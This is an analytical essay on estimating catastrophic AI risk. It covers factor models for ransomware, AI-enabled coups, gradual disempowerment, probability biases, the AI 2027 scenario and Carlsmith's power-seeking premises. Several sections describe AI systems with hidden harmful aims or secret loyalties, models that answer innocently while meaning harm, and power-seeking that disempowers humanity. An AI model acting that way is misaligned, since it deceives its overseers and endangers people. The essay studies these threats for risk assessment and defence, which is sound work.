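Murray and colleagues check the result against a published figure for worldwide ransom payments. Their ten gangs, with about 100 members in total, would collect about $20 million a year. If the roughly 3,000 people they believe to be in the business earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, compared with the published figure of $813 million for 2024. This is some evidence that the product of the factors is about the right size, but it can't confirm the individual factors. Ten gangs that each made 400 attempts a year and succeeded half as often would match the published figure equally well.

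To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model able to solve particular test problems. They also put similar questions to a language model playing five different experts. For the ransomware scenario, the language model's most likely value for the number of gangs rose from 10 to about 12 with the best AI of late 2025, and to about 18 with an AI that could solve every test problem. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about the probability of success at each step. The number of people who will attempt an attack may therefore be harder to estimate than how difficult the attack is.

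The researchers warn against using their figures directly for decisions, and several of the limits they list concern the counting of actors:

- Criminals divide up the work. One person may steal passwords and sell them to somebody else who carries out the attack, so a single attack can involve several actors, and an actor may perform only part of it.
- For an attack that nobody has yet attempted, the starting number of actors is zero. No percentage increase applied to zero gives a useful estimate.
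- More people will probably try an attack as it becomes likelier to succeed, but the method doesn't model the link between these two factors.
- The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, and leave out any new defences that their victims might adopt.

An average annual loss is a sensible summary of ransomware attacks that succeed 128 times a year, but it is much less useful for an attack that might happen once a century and kill millions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme outcomes need separate modelling. For such an outcome, an analyst can still multiply the number of actors by the number of attempts each makes, but should then use the total as n in the formula for "at least one". If ten groups each made five independent attempts, and each attempt had one chance in 10,000 of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe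 would be about 0.5%.

### Whether many copies of an AI are one actor

A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model at the same time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has given the model a harmful aim. Because the copies came from one training process, either all of them have the aim or none does, so the chance that at least one has it and the chance that all of them have it are both 1%. An analyst who treated 1,000 copies as independent actors, each with a 1% chance of having the aim, would wrongly conclude that at least one almost certainly has it, and that a scenario needing all 1,000 to cooperate is impossible.

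For questions about motive, identical copies are best counted as one actor, much as SaferAI's researchers count a gang with a common plan as one. But the copies have different opportunities, because each works on its own task, with its own instructions and its own access to other computers, and one may find an unguarded system that the others never see. If the model misbehaves only in response to some rare kind of request, having more copies handle more requests makes it more likely that one of them will receive such a request. An analyst could therefore use a single step for "the model has a harmful aim" and then, conditional on that aim, apply the formula for "at least one" to the copies' opportunities.

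The copies can also diverge if different users give them conflicting goals or further training changes some of them. Counting them as one actor is then a poor approximation, and the scenario needs an extra step in which they coordinate. The same applies to systems from different companies, although learning that one has a harmful aim could still be a reason to suspect the others.

### How AI could reduce the number of human helpers

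The distinction between one actor and many matters most where a scenario needs cooperation. A person who wants to seize control of a country has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the government running, and these people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the head of state. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into its systems before the army or the government adopted them. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design and hacking.

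Replacing people with copies of a loyal AI can greatly reduce the number of independent decisions a plot requires. Suppose a plot needs ten officers, and each has a 70% chance of going along given that the earlier ones have. The chance that all ten agree is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If AI systems whose obedience is certain replace eight of them, the chance rises to 49%. The leader doesn't have to persuade each copy of a loyal AI separately, however many there are, because its training has already settled whom it obeys.

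A critic can reply that the plotter still needs human helpers, but at an earlier stage. Before AI can replace an army, ministers have to order the systems, engineers have to build them, inspectors have to approve them and generals have to put them into service. Any of these people could insist that the systems refuse unlawful orders. If they succeeded, thousands of AI soldiers would all refuse the plotter, because the copies share the same loyalty. Other parts of the government, or other countries, might also have their own AI systems to resist with. On this view, a coup could even need the cooperation of more people than before.

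This is a good reason to include the earlier decisions in the scenario, but they may be weaker obstacles than the ones they replace. A soldier ordered to fire on a parliament knows what the order is for, while an official who approves a contract for military drones to save money or keep up with a rival country may have no idea that anyone will use them in a coup. If an AI system's loyalty is secret, even a careful inspector could miss it. So the probability that each of these people goes along might be close to 1. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers and governments to audit AI systems for hidden loyalties and to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. These measures would create new points at which a person or an AI system could refuse.

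### Scenarios with no decisive act

Every scenario so far has included a person or an AI whose act brings about the disaster. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers to avoid the term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have no clear one. Chin classes the risk from AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction as linear and attributable to a single agent. A malicious person gets help from an AI, makes the weapon and releases it. Other harms arise from feedback and cascading failures among many interacting agents, and nobody can trace them to a single participant.

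*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops a scenario of "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until it can no longer recover from a shock. In the usual "decisive" account, an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over, kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and household devices have become entry points for criminals. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. A society without this earlier damage might have survived the blackout, but in this one financial markets collapse, riots spread, and governments too distrusted and divided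 to cooperate drift into wars.

The tests for a separate step give odd results here, because no individual fake video or dismissal is necessary. The outcome would have been the same without it. Rating the harms separately and adding up the scores doesn't work either. Bales, who defends a similar account, argues that the harms would make one another much worse, so their combined effect would greatly exceed the sum of their separate effects. SaferAI's researchers don't claim that their method works for such diffuse risks, which build up through cascading effects over time.

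An analyst can count conditions and shocks. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society must become too fragile to recover from a certain kind of shock, and such a shock must arrive while society is still that fragile. The shock could be the cyberattack, but a pandemic, a financial crash or a war might also be enough, so the shock is an OR gate with many inputs. If some sufficient shock had an independent 5% chance of arriving each year, a society that stayed fragile for 20 years would have a 64% chance of experiencing one. Restoring its resilience after five years would lower that to 23%. Here the length of the fragile period matters more than the number of disruptions that caused it.

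An analyst would still need to know when society had become fragile enough. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring different sectors for early warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, but doesn't specify the thresholds. It is also unclear whether the damage would be permanent, since past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That is evidence that a crisis can become global, but weaker evidence that the world could not recover, because after COVID-19 it largely did. "Society never recovers" should therefore be a separate step with its own probability.

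In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and these people can withhold what they provide. People lose this influence if AI does the work, generates the revenue and fights the wars. In the catastrophe the paper describes, each company and government adopts AI because it performs better than people do, until humans can no longer change the direction of their own society. This requires no shock, no plot against humanity and no AI rebellion. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from much the same premise, but in their scenario somebody deliberately exploits people's loss of influence.

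Gradual disempowerment doesn't require every company to adopt AI, so counting each company's decision as a required step would wrongly make it look impossible. If each of 1,000 companies had an independent 70% chance of replacing most of its staff, the chance that all of them did so would be less than one in 10¹⁵⁰, but the chance that more than half did would be almost 100%. Competition makes each decision matter even less, since a company that refuses may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

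It makes more sense to count the ways people keep their influence, such as paid work, taxes, military service, voting and culture, and ask which would have to fail. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect them to fail independently. Those who gain wealth from AI could use it to influence elections and public opinion, so if people lost influence over the economy, they would be more likely to lose influence over the state.

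People would also have repeated chances to change course. Suppose that voters could stop the process at any of five elections, held every four years, and that each time they had a 30% chance of doing so. The probability that they would fail at all five is 17%. But their influence would be shrinking, and if their chances of success were instead 30%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the probability of failing every time would be 36%. An analyst who counted years instead of elections would have 20 chances instead of five, and would have to give each one a lower probability of success to describe the same scenario.

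## How people misjudge chains and lists of causes

An analyst who has divided a scenario into sensible steps still has to judge how likely each one is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people judge the same event differently depending on how it is described, and that they make systematic mistakes with chains of events and lists of alternatives. Some of these mistakes make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is, and others make it seem less likely.

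### The conjunction fallacy

A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge that it is. Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Their best-known problem describes Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright woman of 31 who studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description fit her better while making it less likely to be true. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the character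 sketch and mentioned only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

Another of their experiments is closer to the judgments people make about AI. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Each forecaster saw only one question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two averages can't both be right, because an invasion was only one way relations might have broken down.

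Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland than how likely the two events are together. The conditional probability is much higher, and it pulls up their estimate of the joint probability. In terms of the chain rule, people give too much weight to P(break | invasion) and too little to P(invasion).

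Adding a cause raised estimates less when people would probably have thought of it anyway. The forecasters gave an average probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. A less obvious cause made more difference when students ranked the possible crimes of a meek importer under police investigation. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The figure was 50% among students whose version added that he killed the employee to stop them talking to the police.

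### Whether people misread the question

Critics have suggested that people understand the rule but read the question differently than researchers intend. For example, "Linda is a bank teller" might seem to imply that she isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the statement, and 57% of a new group still rated the conjunction as more likely. People might also take "probable" to mean something like "fits the evidence". But when Tversky and Kahneman asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, without mentioning probability, 56% still chose the conjunction.

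In another of their tests, which avoided the words "and" and "probable", students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green added at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so the shorter is the better bet. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, presumably because its larger share of greens better matched the die.

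Ralph Hertwig argued that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone who belongs to either group, and that the effect disappears when researchers ask for numbers of people instead of probabilities. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tested these claims in an "adversarial collaboration", in which the two opponents agreed on the experiments in advance and worked with an arbiter. Hertwig's reading of "and" could explain the forecasters' answers about Poland, since "an invasion or a suspension" is more likely than a suspension. It can't explain a similar result where the wording was "causing" instead of "and". Students gave an average probability of 2.2% for a flood that drowned over 1,000 people in North America and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake causing such a flood.

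Hertwig's point about numbers has more support, including some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results. They asked students how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. Anyone who gave a higher number for the second question made the error.

| How they asked | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| For percentages | 65% |
| For percentages, including the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
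| For numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| For numbers out of 100 men, including the number over 55 | 11% |

The 85% for Linda is therefore a poor guide to how often people make this mistake in general, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to elicit it. Training in statistics also helps, but mainly when people can compare the two descriptions directly. Among graduate students who had taken statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated the two statements about Linda. But 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it when they ranked eight statements, including those two. Someone reading a story about an AI catastrophe is more like the forecasters, since they see the detailed version and aren't asked about the plain one.

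### Gambles on chains and on alternatives

In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a chain of events to be more likely than one of its own steps. People can also overestimate a chain's probability without ranking it above any of its steps. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) found this by offering people a choice of gambles. There were three kinds of gamble, in which the player drew marbles and put each one back before drawing again.

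| The player wins by drawing | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| One red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 0.50 |
| Seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 |
| At least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52 |

Most people preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one in seven, choosing the worse bet both times. The usual explanation is anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a given starting number. People start from 90% and don't go down far enough for the seven successes, or start from 10% and don't go up far enough for the seven chances. The bets in each choice differ by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

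Later experiments support the finding about chains but complicate the explanation. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with causally unrelated ones, and concluded that people use several strategies. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that when people had more experience of the separate events, their estimates for conjunctions followed the true probabilities more closely but on the whole remained too high.

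People sometimes judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, although it can't be. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that this error is very common and that it doesn't come from reading "A or B" as "A or B but not both". The pattern of errors suggests that people take something like an average of the two probabilities. Someone who thinks one route to catastrophe has a 40% chance and another has a 10% chance might put the chance of either happening at about 25%, when it must be at least 40%. Adding an improbable route to a list could therefore make the whole list less convincing.

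If a catastrophe requires seven steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, its probability is 48%, and people will tend to guess higher. If any one of seven independent failures is enough to cause it, and each has a 10% chance, the probability is 52%, and people will tend to guess lower. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether catastrophe or survival requires several things to happen.

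### Causes missing from the list

A list of alternatives can also be incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), tested whether people notice. They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many delays each branch of a fault tree would account for. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. Those students should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems".

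The table shows how far they did so. Its averages come from *Facts vs. Fears*, a later review by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The third column is the sum of what people with the full tree gave to "other" and to the three branches missing from the shorter tree.

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if they allowed for the missing branches | "Other" on the shorter tree |
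|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the causes that people could still see. For instance, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% among the students in the first row. The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That description is a little harsh, because on the same tree the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%, although the groups of mechanics were small.

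These answers concern only how to divide up failures that have already happened. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. This result is more worrying for estimates of AI risk, because it suggests that a short list of routes to catastrophe can make the total risk seem too small. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split in two. Adding detail to the branches made little difference.

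The sceptic in the invented example of the rogue model and the thief made a similar mistake by considering only the rogue model. Marcus may be making the same mistake when he says he has never seen anyone explain well how AI would cause extinction. If he has heard three unconvincing explanations, he may give too little weight to a fourth that nobody has thought of. But the experiment doesn't show that there is a fourth. Fischhoff and colleagues knew the ignition system was missing from their tree because they had removed that branch themselves, and nobody has a complete tree for AI to compare with. Barrett and Baum's tree has catch-all entries for causes they hadn't listed, which at least remind an analyst to allow for them. But the students also had such an entry and made too little use of it.

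Experts tend to be overconfident about their numbers too. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they think has a 98% chance of containing the right answer, the answer falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used the same procedure to set its ranges, and a committee that reviewed the study was certain the ranges were too narrow.

### Support theory

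Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of why a longer list seems more probable. On their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against its alternative A, is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s(H) is the support for a description H, roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when somebody thinks about it. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" covers the same deaths as "death from natural causes", but it usually has more support because it reminds people of particular diseases. Tversky and Koehler call this kind of rewriting "unpacking".

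Suppose a reader gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 2 and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" a support of 8, and so puts the risk at 2/10, or 20%. A campaigner and a sceptic could each change this estimate without giving the reader any new evidence about AI. If the campaigner unpacks the catastrophe into rogue AI, terrorism, war and other causes, its support might rise to 4, and the risk to 4/12, or 33%. If the sceptic instead unpacks the alternative into better safety research, strict regulation, slow progress and other reasons for survival, its support might rise to 14, and the risk would fall to 2/16, or about 13%.

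Tversky and Koehler tested whether people give high estimates because they take a researcher's mention of a cause, such as cancer, as a hint that it is common. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was arbitrary, so it could not be a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

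The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% and proposed an extension of the theory to allow for this. An analyst therefore can't correct a list of AI risks by subtracting a standard amount for unpacking.

Changing one's mind after reading a longer list isn't always a mistake. If a driver had forgotten that ignition systems fail, a tree with an ignition branch would improve the driver's estimate. A sensible check is to estimate the whole, then each part, and see whether the parts add up to the whole after allowing for any overlap. If they don't, at least one estimate is wrong, though the check alone isn't enough to tell which.

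### The dispute over AI 2027

The best-known detailed story about AI is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it develops superhuman AI, and it has a disastrous ending and a more hopeful one. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus said the story reminded him of the Linda problem. He called it masterful for making a nightmare vivid, but complained that it doesn't describe other scenarios or estimate how likely they are. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same complaint about futurists generally, because each detail they add makes a prediction less probable even though it seems more plausible.

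Experience with other technologies gives some support to this worry. Slovic and colleagues argue that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, because discussion makes the hazard easier to imagine. They cite the scientists who first drew public attention to the hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. The public praised these scientists at first. Then speculation grew, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

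The scenario's creators can reply that the story illustrates a class of outcomes, and that they aren't predicting each detail. In their summary, which Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, they predict that the effect of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, then present the scenario as a "best guess about what that might look like". Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* has practically no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than an abstract warning would. Marcus's complaint that the creators ignored other possibilities is somewhat unfair, because they also wrote a hopeful ending from roughly the same premises as the disastrous one and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

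In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note to explain the date in its title. The note said that 2027 had been its most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), but that its median dates were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 17% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and the rest to later years, with no later year above 10%. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance of a later date, and the median is 2029. One contributor, commenting on LessWrong under *Thoughts on AI 2027*, gave a median in the second half of 2028.

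The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, makes a more basic criticism of the method in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. The essay says that the scenario was built by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, and that people who plan a building or a software project this way usually finish late. Any particular delay may be unlikely, but there are many possible delays. If each of ten steps has an independent 20% chance of running late, the chance that none does is only 11%. The planner overestimates the chance of a chain of successes, as people did with Bar-Hillel's gambles.

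The same method shows why we can't infer the probability of an outcome from the low probability of one story that leads to it. Suppose a writer makes ten choices about what happens next, each time picking a development with a 60% chance given what came before. The complete story has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But many of the versions the writer rejected might end in the same catastrophe. If half of all possible versions did, the catastrophe's probability could be above or below 50%, depending on how probable those versions were, and we could infer almost nothing about it from the 0.6% alone.

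It helps to ask which details the outcome depends on. The story assumes that one AI company has a clear lead. A commenter involved in the project's wargames had come to see the race as closer than they once did, but still thought the assumption a reasonable guess. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* objects that OpenBrain's research speeds up too early, but ranks the scenario among the most realistic its writer had read. Correcting such details might change the date or the number of companies involved without making a catastrophe much less likely. But if the catastrophe could happen only when one company had a long lead, a close race would make it much less likely. One can reasonably reply that a story stands for a class of outcomes, but somebody still has to define the class and estimate its probability separately, because readers who go by how convincing the story feels will tend to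 overestimate that probability.

### Long chains and low probabilities

A scenario with many steps can still be probable. If ten steps each have a 99% chance given the ones before, all ten will happen about 90% of the time. People sometimes cite the Linda problem as evidence that any scenario with many steps is improbable, but the conjunction rule implies only that the whole scenario is no more probable than any of its parts.

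The rule doesn't determine which estimate to change, either. One group of forecasters in Istanbul may have overestimated the chance of an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break, or the group that considered the break alone may have guessed too low because no cause came to mind. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both possibilities. Similarly, somebody who finds *AI 2027* more believable than "an AI catastrophe within ten years" has made a mistake, and could correct it by lowering the probability of the story or raising that of the catastrophe.

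Writing down a probability for each step and multiplying gives some protection against the error in Bar-Hillel's gambles, where people judged the chain as a whole and overestimated its probability. It can also lead to the opposite error, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many stages and gives each too low a probability.

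## Estimates of AI risk that multiply a chain of steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021). Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He broke one kind of AI catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

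In this catastrophe, people lose control of AI systems, which permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. Carlsmith was worried about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

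| Premise | What it claims will happen by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
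| Damage | Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he should perhaps add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit all six premises. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess varied with his mood between 1% and 10%. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the individual premises.

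Both totals are now out of date, but the premises still help show where people disagree. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, gave probabilities for the same six premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that they gave 80% to feasibility, 90% to incentives, 58% to alignment difficulty, 25% to damage, 5% to disempowerment and 40% to catastrophe. Their first three figures multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, and their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The superforecasters expected dangerous systems to be a more serious problem than he did, but were far more confident that people would cope.

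### The premises in December 2026

Events have largely confirmed the premises about feasibility and incentives. AI systems now outperform the best humans at some tasks in mathematics and programming, and companies compete to sell them as agents that plan and carry out long projects. Someone could still argue that no existing system is strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, which is harder to test than skill. The difficulty of alignment is as disputed as ever. No AI system has yet caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and according to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. That is reassuring for now, but the damage and disempowerment premises cover every system up to 2070.

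If feasibility and incentives are set to 1 and the rest left alone, the product becomes

1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

Carlsmith's last four figures already assumed that the first two premises were true, but he was averaging over many ways in which they might come true, including some in which APS systems arrived in the 2060s after decades of safety research. Learning that the systems arrived early should therefore change those figures. Early arrival gives researchers less time to prepare, and it leaves more than forty years before the deadline in which something could go wrong.

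The later figures may also be too high. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has given good grounds for expecting AI systems to seek power on the scale that a catastrophe needs. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he cares about other things too. He also asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that language models understand what people want much better than the simple systems in older examples of misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do when acting on its own, since a system that meant harm would have a reason to give the same answer.

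Two readers could accept that APS systems have arrived and still move in opposite directions. The figures in the last two rows are invented.

| Judge | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith in 2021 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 9.9% |
| A reader alarmed by the early arrival | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 21% |
| A reader persuaded by Thorstad | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.5% |

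Thorstad's reader ends up below Carlsmith's original 5%, even though a third of the chain has come true.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiplied together come to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at about 74%.

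Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this forecast as his main example. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes three mistakes that make a long list of stages produce too small a number:

- The forecaster multiplies probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages have happened. Even one who knows the rule may change too little, because imagining that Trump has won the early primaries is less persuasive than watching him do it.
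- Some stages are optional. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later reference article, notes that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so each extra stage pushes the answer down.

The last mistake is easy to calculate. Suppose a cautious forecaster never gives any stage more than 0.8. With ten stages, the highest possible answer is

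0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%, even if the event is practically certain. With twenty stages it is about 1%. Ten equally likely stages reach 90% only at about 99% each, and somebody who has read about overconfidence will be reluctant to write down 99% ten times in a row. Yudkowsky concludes that people shouldn't reason this way at all.

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct probability of the whole chain. If the answer is wrong, the estimator has failed to condition each step on the earlier ones, treated an optional step as required, or been reluctant to assign high probabilities. These errors can be corrected without giving up the method.

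Jeff Kaufman defended himself on roughly these grounds in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had estimated the chances that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky had called the estimate a "ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it unlikely that reviving someone as a computer simulation would be too expensive, because a civilisation that could do it at all would probably have very cheap computers. He also said he wasn't ignoring alternatives, because he saw only one serious route to revival. He admitted, however, that it is hard to imagine several surprising things having happened and then think clearly about the next.

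Kaufman also noted that businesses successfully use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers. This is a good answer to the claim that multiplying stages never works, but businesses have data on how many people leave at each stage, and there is no such data on how often trillion-dollar damage leads to disempowerment. Forecasting competitions are a closer precedent. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, quoted in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

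Optional stages are a particular problem when estimating AI risk because the routes to catastrophe differ so much. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse the ways an AI catastrophe could happen without quantifying any of them, and they warn against multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access in one universal formula. Autonomy, for example, is optional for catastrophe as a whole. An AI that attacks on its own account needs a good deal of it, but a person can do severe harm with a system that has very little.

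Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also inflate an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point about lists of alternatives. Someone who thinks it reckless to give any of ten independent routes less than 5% will put the chance of at least one at 40% or more, even if most of the routes are absurd.

### What a passed stage is evidence for

Failing to condition each stage's probability on passing the earlier ones is the hardest mistake to correct, because passing a stage can be evidence about the whole model behind an estimate. A forecaster who gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage had a model of the Republican Party in which he was a weak candidate. Each victory should have made both that model and the low figures for the remaining stages less believable.

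Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a sceptical model, which gives each of six stages a 50% chance, and 10% confident in a rival model, which gives each stage a 95% chance. Each stage that occurs should, by Bayes' rule, make the forecaster more confident in the rival model, which gave it a higher probability.

| Stage | Chance on the sceptical model alone | Chance given that the earlier stages passed, allowing for both models |
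|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% |
| 4 | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | 50% | 77% |
| 6 | 50% | 83% |
| All six | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Once the first four stages have occurred, the forecaster should be 59% confident in the rival model and put the chance that both remaining stages occur at 64%, compared with 25% under the sceptical model. A small initial doubt about the sceptical model makes the whole chain more than five times as likely as it would be under that model alone.

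A comment under Yudkowsky's essay applies the same idea to Kaufman's estimate, which implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If both did go well, the commenter suggested, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful business. Such a business would also improve the chances of most of the later stages.

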